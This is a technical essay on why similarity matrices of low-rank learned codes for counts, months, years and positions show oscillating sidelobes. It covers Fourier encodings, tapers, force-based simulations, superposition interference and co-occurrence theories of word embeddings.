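Voelker (2020), in *A short letter on the dot product between rotated Fourier transforms*, derived the similarity of two numbers that differ by d. It is the average of cos(φ_j d) over all coordinates. If the phases are uniformly distributed between −π and π, the expected value is

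sin(πd)/(πd),

which is the sinc function. It reaches zero at d = 1, falls to −0.22 near d = 1.43 and then oscillates with decreasing height. Earlier work had conjectured that the similarity was a Gaussian curve, which has no sidelobes. Frady, Kleyko and colleagues (2021), in *Computing on Functions Using Randomized Vector Representations*, prove that the sinc function results from uniform phases in three versions of the encoding that combine vectors in different ways.

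The sinc function is zero at whole-number distances, so the codes for different whole numbers are nearly orthogonal and the ringing is invisible. The ringing appears when the steps are smaller. If each character adds 0.1 to x, similarity reaches zero at a lag of 10 characters and its lowest point at 14.

These vectors often have a thousand or more coordinates, but the code is effectively low-dimensional and sharply cut, so low rank still explains the ringing. A step of 0.1 leaves only the slowest tenth of the possible frequencies, so the expected similarity matrix for 150 counts has about 15 large eigenvalues, and the rest are close to zero. The matrix's leading eigenvector is a Slepian sequence. With 1,024 coordinates, the random choice of phases changes a typical similarity at larger lags by only about 0.02, so the trough of −0.22 is still clear.

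The distribution of phases acts as the taper. Every coordinate has the same length, but a designer can reduce the weight of fast waves by drawing fewer large phases. For example, a triangular distribution between −π and π gives a similarity equal to the square of sin(πd/2)/(πd/2), which is never negative and first reaches zero at d = 2. The triangular distribution is Fejér's taper for a continuous range of frequencies. Frady and colleagues chose other distributions to produce similarities close to Gaussian, Laplace and triangular curves.

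Salomon Bochner proved that a continuous function of the lag is a possible similarity function if and only if it is a sum or integral of waves with no negative weights. A designer can use any of the tapers above, because their weights are all positive, but can't cancel a sidelobe by giving a wave a negative weight.

The code repeats if its phases are whole multiples of a basic angle. *Computing with Residue Numbers in High-Dimensional Representation* (2023) uses such phases to represent numbers by their remainders after division by m. The similarity is a row of sinc functions spaced m apart. For whole numbers, it equals 1 when they differ by a multiple of m and 0 otherwise.

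*On periodic distributed representations using Fourier embeddings* (Chouinard, 2026) compares two ways of drawing frequencies for a circle, using frequencies from −5 to 5 as an example. Drawing them uniformly gives a Dirichlet kernel with negative lobes, while drawing them from a bell-shaped distribution gives a smooth curve that stays positive. With a standard deviation of 1, the smooth peak is more than three times as wide at half height as the Dirichlet peak. Frequencies 4 and 5 hardly ever occur, so part of the available range is almost unused. A broader distribution would narrow the peak, but the distribution would also end more abruptly at frequency 5, and the sidelobes would return.

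### Telling a taper from a sharp cut in a trained model

We can check whether a trained model tapers its code by computing the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix and ordering them by the frequency of their eigenvectors. In a sharply cut code, the eigenvalues are nearly level up to some frequency and then drop close to zero within one or two steps, whereas in a tapered code they decline across the whole range, so the last ones before the cut are small compared with the first.

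Intermediate cases are likely, and even a partial decline in the weights has a large effect. If the weights in the five-dimensional example fall linearly, the lowest similarity is −0.19 when frequency 2 has 80% of the constant's weight and −0.08 when it has 50%. The weights don't need to reach zero to keep the sidelobes small. In Harris's figures for longer tapers, the Hamming taper, which is similar to Hann's, falls only to 8% of its maximum, and its sidelobes stay below 1% of the peak.

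The total variance in the first few components can't be used to tell a sharply cut code from a tapered one. In Haiku, six components hold 95% of the variance of the average vectors for character counts. A sharply cut code would reach that total with about 16% in each component, while a code whose weights fall linearly to zero at the seventh would reach it with shares running from about 27% down to 5%. The comparison has to start with the first wave, because PCA removes the constant term.

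A declining spectrum also doesn't prove that training selected for smaller sidelobes, because the eigenvalues of a wide band decline even without a taper, as they do for the triangular band at rank 21. To attribute the decline to a taper, we would need to determine the target band independently, for example from how precisely the task requires the model to represent the count.

The change between layers is easier to test. If Haiku's peak narrows from layer 0 to layer 3 while the number of dimensions stays about the same, the eigenvalues of the faster waves should grow relative to those of the slower ones, which would make the cut sharper.

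## Ringing in codes found by optimization

Training moves a transformer's vectors in small steps that reduce the error in predicting text. It does not compute eigenvectors, and no step compares a similarity matrix with a target. If the truncation argument holds generally, ringing should also appear when vectors reach their positions only by attracting and repelling one another.

### Points that attract and repel

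Gurnee and colleagues tested this with a simulation of 100 points on a sphere of radius 1, in 3 to 8 dimensions. The points have a fixed order around a closed loop, so point 100 is next to point 1, and the lag d between two points is the number of steps between them the shorter way round. Points within a chosen lag w attract each other, and all other pairs repel. At each time step of 0.01, the program sums the forces on each point, updates the point's velocity with some friction, moves the point and puts it back on the sphere.

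If r is the straight-line distance between two points, the published force law is:

- for d ≤ w, a pull of (1 − (d − 1)/2)/r
- for d > w, a push of min(5, 1/r)/r.

Beyond a distance of 0.2 the push is 1/r², the same law as for two equal electric charges.

In the main run, the sphere is in six dimensions and w is 6, a value Gurnee and colleagues chose to match the error of their probes. In the published formula, the pull is zero at lag 3 and points at lags 4 to 6 repel, although the paper describes all six neighbours on each side as attracting. Dividing by w instead of 2 would make all six attract, so the formula may contain a misprint.

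The points settle into a rippled curve, and the table of their inner products has two rings beside the diagonal. Distant points repel each other even when they are already at right angles, and nothing in the program requires them to be orthogonal.

The result still resembles truncation because of the energy that the push reduces. A push of 1/r² corresponds to an energy of 1/r, and two unit vectors with similarity s are √(2 − 2s) apart. For small s,

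1/r = (1/√2)(1 + s/2 + 3s²/8 + …).

The term in s² penalises any similarity between distant points, positive or negative, as squared error does when the target is zero. The term in s penalises the total similarity, which, over all pairs, is lowest when the vectors add up to zero. The simulation therefore acts roughly like truncation without the constant wave. Each row of similarities must then average about zero, so a positive peak requires negative values elsewhere. The approximation is loose in six dimensions, where many similarities are not small.

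### More rings, but shallower ones

Gurnee and colleagues report that ringing increases when the attractive zone shrinks or the number of dimensions rises. The effect of a smaller zone agrees with truncation, where a narrower target deepens the first trough. The effect of more dimensions seems to conflict with truncation, where adding dimensions makes that trough shallower.

The conflict disappears if we count the rings separately from measuring their height. Take 100 values on a circle and give equal weight to the slowest waves, leaving out the constant:

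| Dimensions | Frequencies | First trough | Next peak | Second trough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2 | −0.56 at lag 29 | 0 at lag 50 | none |
| 6 | 1, 2, 3 | −0.44 at lag 21 | 0.02 at lag 35 | −0.33 at lag 50 |
| 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | −0.38 at lag 16 | 0.04 at lag 27 | −0.26 at lag 39 |

Each added pair of dimensions creates another swing, moves the existing ones closer to the diagonal, and makes the first trough shallower. A heatmap would show more stripes, which fits the description of more ringing. These figures are only a guide to the simulation, because its solutions don't have to be equally weighted waves.

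As the number of points grows and the attractive zone covers a smaller share of them, the curve bends more sharply. According to Gurnee and colleagues, it approaches a space-filling curve in the limit.

### The seam of a baseball

In three dimensions, the points settle into a closed curve like the seam of a baseball. A simple curve of this shape has the coordinates

x = 0.7 cos t + 0.3 cos 3t, y = 0.7 sin t − 0.3 sin 3t, z = 0.92 sin 2t.

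Every point on the curve is at distance 1 from the centre, but the similarities between points depend on where we start. From t = 45°, at the top of one lobe, similarity falls to −0.84 after a quarter turn and rises to 0.68 after half a turn, where the curve passes over the top again. From t = 0, it is zero after a quarter turn and −1 after half a turn. The similarity matrix is therefore not circulant, although the same rules apply to all 100 points.

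In three dimensions, the simulation often gets stuck because a random closed curve on an ordinary sphere crosses itself, and the repulsion stops the strands from passing through each other. Gurnee and colleagues suggest widening the attractive zone until the points form a great circle and then narrowing the zone, or starting in four dimensions, where the strands have room to go around each other.

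They compare the seam with three curves that Modell and colleagues had plotted. Two come from an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns text into a vector with 3,072 coordinates. The inputs were sentences about named colours for one curve and about the dates of the year for the other. The third curve shows the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, after a sparse autoencoder (a network that, like a crosscoder, splits vectors into features) had isolated them from the rest of the residual stream. In the first three principal components, the colours and dates form bent loops, and the years form a bent open curve.

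The likeness is suggestive, but the plots project the models' curves onto three dimensions, and a curve that uses many dimensions can look like a seam in such a projection. The cosine similarities are more direct evidence. Modell and colleagues found that the similarity between dates falls with calendar distance at first but stops matching it at large distances. Ringing would cause such a mismatch, although other distortions could too.

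The curve for years is also dilated, with later years spaced farther apart. Distances along it correlate at 0.99 with differences in log(2019 − year), where 2019 is the year GPT-2 was released. On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is nearly six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. In Haiku, by contrast, the resolution is finest at low counts.

### What "optimal" refers to

Gurnee and colleagues call rippled representations optimal. In the truncation argument, "optimal" means having the smallest squared error for a given rank, measured against a target the researcher chooses.

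In the simulation, the points settle at a local minimum of an energy, so small changes to the arrangement would not lower the energy, though a very different arrangement might. The force law determines the energy. If the push between points faded faster with distance, points that are already far apart would affect each other less, and the rings could have different heights.

Training a language model minimises its prediction loss. Gurnee and colleagues show that the count subspace matters for this loss, because deleting it raises the loss substantially, though only where the next token is a newline. This doesn't establish that the curve in the subspace is the best one available. To test that, one could replace the curve with another six-dimensional code, such as a tapered one, retrain the layers that read it and compare the losses.

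Ringing occurs under more than one objective, since both constructions produce it. Both keep distant values apart in few dimensions and allow negative similarities. Whether training imposes the same pressures would have to be tested.

### Sidelobes as interference

Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then can't all be orthogonal, so activating one partly activates others. In its May 2023 update, Anthropic measures this interference by the inner product of two features' vectors. By that definition, a similarity matrix for counts shows the interference between each pair of counts, and ringing is a striped pattern in that interference.

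In the same update, Olah and Batson studied interference among features on a circle. They picked a random angle and activated the features near it, with strengths that followed a cosine and reached zero at a set distance. A small network had to compress these activations into fewer dimensions and reconstruct them. When they varied the distance, they saw the network divide the circle into separate units, which they called emergent discretization. They described the results as extremely preliminary and suspected that the finest division might be a failure of training.

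Gurnee and colleagues apply the idea to the ten decoder vectors for character counts. Each feature could have its own direction if the number of dimensions were unlimited, but in a few dimensions the similarity matrix has a wider diagonal, with stripes on either side.

A later paper, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), examines which interference matters. It gives two ways to find the unwanted part of a weight that connects two features sharing dimensions with others. We can subtract the weight that an uncompressed network would have, or delete the weight and see whether the loss rises.

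Under the first definition, both the sidelobes and the widening of the main lobe count as interference, since neither is in the banded target. The widening contributes more of the interference than the sidelobes do, as it did for the triangular band.

Olah and colleagues also trained two copies of a toy network, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starts. The useful weights agreed between the copies, but the interference weights were unrelated. Ringing should instead be similar across training runs, because the order of the counts determines which pairs overlap. Dictionaries of different sizes agree in Haiku, but this can't confirm the prediction because they all describe the same network. Training the model a second time would be a proper test.

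The second definition requires measuring the loss. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applies it to a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, rewritten as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. The strongest connection from the token "IN" to an output token raises the probability of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only do harm. Removing the least effective 70% of connections, however, raises the loss by only 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits).

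An equivalent test for ringing would be to remove the sidelobes from a head's attention scores and check whether the loss changes. The sign of the sidelobes probably matters, because a unit with a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, outputs zero for negative sidelobes of any size. A small negative bias can suppress the positive ones as well.

Overlap between features can also be useful. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that when features tend to occur together, as with the months of the year, the overlap between their vectors can help a network reconstruct them. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) separates incidental interference from structural interference, which reflects real relations in the data. For character counts, the main lobe looks structural. If the model's estimate is uncertain between 42 and 43, a vector that partly matches both represents that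 uncertainty well. A positive ring between 42 and 110 has no such justification, so it is more likely to be incidental interference.

### A linear map that slides the code

For the codes produced by truncation, a single linear map takes every vector to the next one, which Gurnee and colleagues prove for values on a circle. Most of the simulated curves have no such map.

Let X be a circulant similarity matrix, and let S be the matrix that shifts a list of numbers one place around the circle. The columns of X^(1/2), the square root of X, are vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, whose inner products are the entries of X. Each v_i equals X^(1/2) e_i, where e_i is the list with a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere.

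Shifting all the values leaves X unchanged, so SX = XS. S therefore also commutes with the square root of X, and

S v_i = S X^(1/2) e_i = X^(1/2) S e_i = X^(1/2) e_(i+1) = v_(i+1).

Let π be the projection onto the top k eigenvectors. If the cut doesn't split a sine–cosine pair, S commutes with π too, which gives

S(π v_i) = π S v_i = π v_(i+1).

So S also slides the truncated code, and within the k-dimensional subspace it acts as a rotation.

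Applying the map e times before taking an inner product changes the similarity from s(j − i) to s(j − i − e), which is largest when j = i + e, for every i. The heads that compare character counts with line widths can therefore use one matrix for all counts. The sidelobes move with the peak, which is why these heads' scores ring.

Conversely, any closed code that a linear map slides must consist of waves. For a code with n values, applying the map n times returns every vector to its start. The map's eigenvalues are therefore nth roots of unity, and every coordinate of the code is a sum of waves that complete whole numbers of cycles. The baseball seam contains frequencies 1, 2 and 3. Sliding it with a linear map would take two dimensions per frequency, or six in total, so no linear map can slide it in three dimensions.

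Gurnee and colleagues observe the sliding property in Haiku, so force balance alone is an incomplete model of its code. Two explanations fit this observation. Training may have favoured waves because later heads need the shift. Alternatively, the map may follow from the symmetry of the target. The proof uses only that symmetry, so a model that approximates a target depending only on lag gets the map even if training does not favour it. In either case, the map in Haiku can only be approximate because the band widens.

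### Codes that cannot be negative

Models of the brain often exclude negative values because a neuron's firing rate can't be negative. This constraint changes the outcome of the optimization.

In similarity matching, a network receives input vectors and produces output vectors with similar inner products. It minimises the sum of squared entries of XᵀX − YᵀY, where the columns of X are now the inputs and the columns of Y are the outputs. *A Neural Network with Local Learning Rules for Minor Subspace Analysis* (2021) explains that when outputs can be positive or negative, this gives the same result as PCA, a projection onto the leading eigenvectors. For inputs with a circulant similarity matrix, the outputs are waves.

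If the outputs can't be negative, every term in their inner product is zero or positive, so the inner product can't have troughs below zero. Two outputs are then orthogonal only if no unit is active in both. *A Neural Network for Semi-Supervised Learning on Manifolds* (2019) describes a version with a similarity threshold, where inputs less similar than the threshold should get orthogonal outputs, which requires separate groups of units for them.

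Anirvan Sengupta and colleagues worked out the consequences in 2018. According to the summary of their work in the review *Neuroscience-inspired online unsupervised learning algorithms* (2019), each unit responds to one stretch of the input curve, and the stretches overlap to cover all of it. When the curve is a circle and the number of units is very large, each response is a truncated cosine, a single bump that is zero everywhere else. *Flexible Online Representation Learning Based on Similarity Matching* (2026) also reports bumps in simulations on rings. The inputs' similarity matrix had rank 2, while the learned matrix was non-negative and had high rank.

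A code made of bumps can also have low rank. For example, six units can be spaced 25 counts apart around a circle of 150 counts. A count that is a fraction f of the way from one unit to the next activates the first with strength cos(90°f), the second with strength sin(90°f) and no others. All the vectors have length one, no similarity is negative, and counts 50 or more apart are exactly orthogonal, so six dimensions are enough to avoid ringing.

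The drawbacks are lower resolution and less symmetry. Neighbouring vectors are 3.6 degrees apart, compared with 5.2 degrees for a code with equal weights on frequencies 1, 2 and 3, which also uses six dimensions. The similarity of two counts depends on where they lie relative to the units, so no linear map shifts the code by one count.

Haiku contains both kinds of code. The activations of its ten count features are non-negative bumps that cover the line, much like the units in similarity matching. Residual-stream coordinates, however, can have either sign. Six dimensions hold most of the variance, so the features' ten decoder vectors overlap, and the similarities between these vectors show ringing. If the vectors were orthogonal, the residual stream would hold a bump code without ringing.

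Non-negativity doesn't always produce single bumps. In *Extracting grid cell characteristics from place cell inputs*, Dordek, Soudry and colleagues (2016) modelled two kinds of neurons that help animals navigate. A place cell fires in one location, whereas a grid cell fires at many locations that form a hexagonal lattice. Their network had 625 simulated place cells as inputs, one output, and a learning rule that finds the first principal component of the inputs. The simulated arena wrapped around at its edges, so the inputs had a circulant covariance matrix and the principal components were waves.

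With unrestricted connection weights, the output formed a square lattice. When Dordek and colleagues allowed only non-negative weights, the lattice became hexagonal, and the average score for how hexagonal the pattern was rose from 0.30 to 1.07 across about 1,500 simulations. Hexagons also required inputs that averaged zero, so plain Gaussian bumps did not produce them. The researchers met this requirement by, for example, surrounding each place cell's peak with a negative ring.

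The output stays periodic here because the constraint applies to the weights of a single unit that maximises the variance of its output. In similarity matching, many non-negative units have to keep dissimilar inputs apart, and each can do so by outputting zero over most of the range.

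## How text statistics produce distance-dependent similarity

The truncation argument starts from a target in which similarity depends only on distance, but it doesn't explain why a language model would have such a target. For words that name points in time, the target comes from text statistics, because how often two month names or two years occur near each other depends mainly on the interval between them. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive the geometry of word vectors from this pattern. Their theory also includes a case where the curve ripples but the similarities don't ring.

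### From word counts to word vectors

Let P_i be the probability of word i in a corpus, and P_ij the probability that words i and j occur together within a short window. If the two words were unrelated, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix measures the departure from this:

M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)).

Each matrix entry is 0 if its two words appear together as often as chance predicts, 0.67 if they appear together twice as often, and −0.67 if half as often. Karkada and colleagues computed the matrix for the 25,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia, using 2.72 billion words. They counted pairs up to 16 words apart and gave closer pairs more weight.

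Word2vec, an early method for learning word vectors, pulls together the vectors of words that occur together and pushes others apart. In earlier work, Karkada and other co-workers showed that this training approximately minimises the sum of squared differences between the vectors' inner products and M*. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best vectors in d dimensions then come from the leading d eigenvectors. Coordinate μ of word i is

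W_iμ = Φ_iμ √|λ_μ|,

where λ_μ is the μ-th eigenvalue and Φ_iμ is the entry for word i in the matching unit eigenvector.

The absolute value appears because word2vec learns two vectors per word, one for the word itself and one for its role as context, which lets it fit negative eigenvalues too. About half the eigenvalues of the Wikipedia matrix are negative. With enough dimensions, the inner products of the word vectors reproduce M* with every eigenvalue made positive. Karkada and colleagues assume for simplicity that no eigenvalues are negative, and they attribute errors in the predicted overall size of the components to this assumption. The predicted relative sizes and frequencies are correct.

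Training word vectors is therefore close to truncation, but the matrix being truncated covers 25,000 words, rather than just the 12 × 12 table of months. A code with 1,000 dimensions severely truncates the full matrix, yet that can still be more than enough dimensions to represent twelve months.

### Months on a circle

The theory assumes that P_ij/(P_i P_j) depends only on the interval between two months. The month entries of the Wikipedia matrix look nearly circulant, consistent with this assumption. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) checked it in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, using a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The averages for each interval accounted for 87% of the variance in the entries.

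Since circulant matrices have waves as eigenvectors, each principal component of the month vectors is a sine or cosine over the year. Its amplitude is the square root of a Fourier coefficient of the similarity function, which for months is close to exponential. If the year runs from −1 to 1, two months that are Δx apart have similarity e^(−|Δx|/σ), summed over neighbouring years because "January" near "April" may mean this January or the next. With many evenly spaced values, the wave with n cycles has k = πn and amplitude

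√(2σ/(1 + σ²k²)).

The exponential fits poorly only on the diagonal, which measures how often a month's name recurs near itself. This mismatch is about the same for every month, so it barely changes the eigenvectors.

The amplitudes fall as the frequency rises, so the first two components trace a circle. The third has two cycles per year and bends the circle into a saddle, a ripple that occurs here without any truncation.

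Whether the similarities ring is a separate matter. On a continuous circle, the summed exponential equals

cosh((1 − |Δx|)/σ) / sinh(1/σ),

which falls steadily up to half a turn for every σ. Subtracting the mean lowers the whole function by a constant, so it can become negative but still can't rise again. A code with enough dimensions reproduces this function exactly.

Suppose similarity decays with a length of two months. After we subtract the mean, eleven dimensions remain, and we can compare the full code with one that keeps only the waves with one and two cycles:

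| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven dimensions | 1 | 0.41 | 0.05 | −0.16 | −0.28 | −0.34 | −0.36 |
| Four dimensions | 1 | 0.76 | 0.21 | −0.29 | −0.50 | −0.46 | −0.41 |

The full code contains waves with up to six cycles, so its curve is more rippled than that of the four-dimensional code, but its similarity never rises with distance. In the four-dimensional code, similarity rises slightly after four months. A decay length of two months is realistic because it makes the eigenvalue for two cycles 42% of the eigenvalue for one cycle, close to the ratio of 44% for the pairs that Storan and colleagues measured.

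### Years on a line

Historical years don't wrap around, and here the exponential function is unusually convenient because we can solve for its eigenvectors exactly. In the limit of many years, the matrix becomes an operator that turns a function f on the interval from −1 to 1 into

u(x) = ∫ e^(−|x − y|/σ) f(y) dy.

Differentiating twice gives u − σ²u″ = 2σf. If f is an eigenfunction φ with eigenvalue λ, then u = λφ, and the equation becomes φ″ = −k²φ with

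λ = 2σ/(1 + σ²k²).

As on the circle, the solutions are sines and cosines with amplitudes given by the square root of λ, but the frequencies differ. At the right-hand end, the integral requires φ′(1) = −φ(1)/σ, so the wave's tangent line there reaches zero a distance σ past the end. For the sines, this means tan k = −σk. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect the sines, but it shifts each cosine by a constant and changes its condition to tan k = k/(1 + σ(1 + σ)k²). Neither equation has evenly spaced solutions, so the waves don't complete a whole number of half-cycles.

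For illustration, take σ = 0.25, which is a decay length of 40 years if the range runs from 1700 to 2020:

| Component | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycles across the range | 0.82 | 1.19 | 1.70 | 2.13 | 2.64 | 3.10 |
| Share of variance | 23% | 17% | 11% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

Karkada and colleagues estimated σ from the co-occurrence of years in Wikipedia and compared the predicted components with the word vectors. As predicted, plotting one component against another gives a Lissajous curve, the figure that two perpendicular oscillations trace. Principal component analysis can produce similar figures by itself, but this test is more informative because the word statistics fix the frequencies and relative amplitudes in advance. The curves for years have kinks at the two world wars, which so many articles discuss that the statistics for those years are unusual. Calendar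 dates also follow Lissajous curves when phrases such as "January 1" count as single words.

Karkada and colleagues obtained the word vectors in these plots by calculating the eigenvectors of M* directly, rather than by training word2vec. The match therefore tests whether the statistics have the assumed symmetry. It is weaker evidence about training, because the claim that word2vec would learn the same vectors rests on the earlier work.

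The waves also explain why a linear probe can read a year from a few components. For evenly spaced values on a circle, the best probe with r components returns the truncated Fourier series of a straight line, and its squared error falls roughly as 1/r. The line becomes a sawtooth when it wraps around the circle, so the probe overshoots near the jump, as in the Gibbs phenomenon.

### The same shapes in a language model

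Karkada and colleagues also gave Gemma 2 2B, an open Google model, prompts such as "In the year 1776" and "The month of the year is January" and took the residual-stream vector at the last token. The vectors for the months form a loop and those for the years form a curved open line, much as the theory predicts, although they judged the match by eye.

The position of "May" relative to the circle of months depends on context. In Wikipedia word vectors, "May" lies away from the circle because the word is usually a verb. In Gemma, a bare "May" stays off the circle through all the layers, but moves towards it after the longer prompt. Storan and colleagues dealt with the same problem by filtering the text, keeping only 16% of the occurrences of "may". With that filter, the first four components matched the predicted circles with an average cosine of 0.96 per month, compared with 0.35 for shuffled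 labels.

Gemma's similarity matrix for years has bright stripes parallel to the diagonal that look like ringing but come from tokenization. The model splits years into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 end in the same tokens and get similar vectors. These stripes stay at lags of 10 and 100 regardless of the number of dimensions, whereas sidelobes from truncation move closer to the diagonal as the number of dimensions increases. Subtracting the mean can't be the cause either, because Karkada and colleagues show the similarities for years without that step.

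The symmetry assumption also holds only approximately for years. If the similarity between two years depended only on the interval between them, it would not produce the dilation that Modell and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

### Truncating the exponential function

To see how much ringing a sharp cut adds, we can return to 150 values on a circle and compare an exponential similarity with the triangular band that reaches zero at lag 10. An exponential with a decay length of 5 has nearly the same total similarity per row, about 10. The table gives the lowest similarity after truncation and rescaling, without subtracting the mean:

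| Rank | Triangular band | Exponential, decay length 5 | Exponential, decay length 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.24 | −0.21 | 0.05 |
| 7 | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.03 |
| 11 | −0.16 | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| 21 | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.05 |

At rank 5, the narrow exponential rings almost as much as the band. Its similarity rises again to 0.17 on the far side of the circle, and the lag at which it falls to half its height increases from 3.5 to 19. The exponential acts as a mild taper because its eigenvalues decline sooner than the band's, so its troughs shrink faster at first as the rank grows. Its wave with five cycles has 48% of the constant's eigenvalue, against 69% for the band.

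If we keep the constant wave, a decay length of 20 produces no ringing at any of these ranks, in the sense of a trough below zero, although at rank 5 the similarity does rise again from 0.05 to 0.13. A decay length of two months in twelve corresponds to 25 values in 150, so truncation should add little ringing to the months.

Negative similarities can also be present before any truncation. The entries of M* are negative for pairs of words that co-occur less often than chance predicts, as some pairs of years do. A trough in the similarity between years could therefore come from a trough in how often those years co-occur in the text.

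### Removing every pair of months

The circle does not come only from how often month names occur together. Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry of M* to zero, as if the month names occurred together only as often as chance predicts, and computed vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors nearly matched the original entries.

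Other words also carry information about the time of year. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". In the model that Karkada and colleagues propose, each seasonal word i has a peak time of year t_i, and its probability at time t is P(i)(1 + g(t − t_i)), where g is a bump with an average of zero. Averaged over the year, the rate at which two words co-occur depends only on their overall frequencies and the gap between their peak times.

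The eigenvalues of this seasonal pattern grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Deleting the months' entries changes only 144 numbers, however large the vocabulary, so it hardly changes the leading eigenvectors when there are enough seasonal words. Twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months. Using the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not recover it, because they don't vary with the season.

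Truncation has a different role here than in ringing. If M* had no negative eigenvalues, vectors with enough dimensions would reproduce the deleted entries as zeros, and the month vectors would all be orthogonal. Vectors with fewer dimensions keep the pattern that many words share but not the zeros, so their similarities are closer to the real statistics than those from an exact reproduction of M*.

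### Chords, stars and family trees

Storan and colleagues extend the theory from shifts around a circle to any group of moves that leaves the co-occurrence statistics unchanged. They prove that the vectors' coordinates are then entries of the group's irreducible representations, the smallest sets of matrices that combine in the same way as the moves. For shifts around a circle, these entries are sines and cosines.

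One example is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. The moves are transposition, which shifts every note by the same interval, and inversion, which exchanges major and minor chords. Replacing the entries of M* that these moves should make equal with their average preserves 82% of its variance. The leading pair of components arranges the chords in the circle of fifths, and the average cosine between the predicted and actual positions is 0.98.

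The chords also show why the choice of lag matters. In the leading plane, each semitone is a turn of 150 degrees, so the similarities between major chords one to five semitones apart are −0.87, 0.50, 0, −0.50 and 0.87. This pattern reflects harmony, since chords a fifth apart appear together more often than chords a semitone apart, but it looks like strong ringing when plotted against semitones. If we order the chords by fifths, the same two components are the slowest waves on the circle.

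For stars and constellations, the moves are rotations of the sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found that language models place 188 such objects on a sphere. If similarity depends only on the angle between two objects, the components should be spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterparts of waves, with three of degree 1, then five of degree 2, and so on. Storan and colleagues found roughly this order in five of seven models. In Mistral Large 2, angle alone accounts for 49% of the variance in similarity, while GPT-OSS-120B shows little of the pattern.

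Storan and colleagues note that a code with too few dimensions loses the components with the smallest eigenvalues, but they don't test for ringing. A short calculation shows that truncation would cause it here too. With equal weights on degrees 0, 1 and 2, the similarity of two objects is (7.5x² + 3x − 1.5)/9, where x is the cosine of the angle between them. The similarity falls to −0.20 at about 102 degrees, then rises to 0.33 on the opposite side of the sphere. This code needs nine dimensions, while the equivalent code on a circle needs five.

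Distance-dependent similarity doesn't always lead to waves. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) studied words arranged in a tree, such as organism, plant, animal, bird and fish. Co-occurrence again falls roughly exponentially with distance, here along the branches. The first eigenvector of the co-occurrence matrix is nearly constant, and the next ones separate plants from animals, then birds from fish, and eventually daisies from poppies. Truncating the matrix removes the finest distinctions first, but the words don't lie on a single line along which similarity could oscillate.

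### Why character counts need a separate account

No word in the text means "42 characters since the last newline", so M* has no row for that count. As Gurnee and colleagues showed, Haiku's attention heads compute the count by adding up token lengths, and the same token can appear at any position in a line. Karkada and colleagues cite Haiku's curve as one of the patterns that motivate their theory, but test it on months, dates, years and US states.

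The variance of the count averages is also more concentrated than an exponential similarity with all its dimensions allows. For evenly spaced values on a line, such a similarity puts at most 91% of the variance in six components and at most 83% in three, whatever the decay length. The count averages have 95% in six components in Haiku and about 97% in three in Llama-3.1-8B. Truncation would explain this, but so would a similarity function that is smoother near lag zero.

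*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) points out that explanations based on co-occurrence describe a fixed geometry, but a transformer changes its vectors from layer to layer. It reports that the average effect of attention over a corpus correlates strongly with co-occurrence, which may be why language models preserve the geometry of months and years. A character count depends on the line, so an average over the corpus doesn't determine it.

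A similar derivation for counts would have to start from how a count helps predict the next word. Counts of 42 and 43 leave almost the same room on a line and so allow almost the same next words, while a count of 110 allows quite different words. If training gave similar vectors to counts with similar consequences, the target similarity matrix would be banded, with high values near the diagonal. But the consequences also depend on the line width, and the co-occurrence theory does not determine the shape of the band or how many dimensions the model uses to represent it.

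## Learned position embeddings in GPT-2 and other transformers

Attention compares tokens without regard to their order, so a transformer needs another source of information about each token's position. GPT-2 stores one vector for each of the 1,024 positions in its input and adds it to the token's own vector before the first layer. The model learns these position vectors during training, along with its other weights. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) classes them as absolute encodings, as opposed to relative encodings, which represent the distance between two tokens.

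Position vectors are cleaner data than character-count vectors because researchers can read them directly from the model's weights instead of averaging over text, which can mix in other variables such as line width. Only the vectors at the ends of the range need care. Wennberg and Henter (2024) point out in *Learned Transformer Position Embeddings Have a Low-Dimensional Structure* that ALBERT, a compact Google model, always has the same special tokens at the first and last positions. Adding any vector to one of these position vectors and subtracting it from the token's vector leaves their sum unchanged, so the two position vectors are largely arbitrary.

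### Periodic similarities and a helix

Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, plotted the cosine similarity between every pair of position vectors in GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa. GPT-2's plot had a clear periodic pattern. In BERT and RoBERTa, which are trained to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, nearby positions had high similarity, but there was no regular pattern farther out. BERT's plot also had a break at position 128, because its training began with texts of 128 tokens and later moved to 512.

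A linear regression predicting position number from the vectors had an average error, over 512 positions, of 1.0 position for GPT-2, 6.1 for RoBERTa and 34.1 for BERT. Wang and Chen attribute the difference to the training task. GPT-2 predicts each token from earlier ones only, while a model that uses tokens on both sides can work with only approximate information about which tokens are close together.

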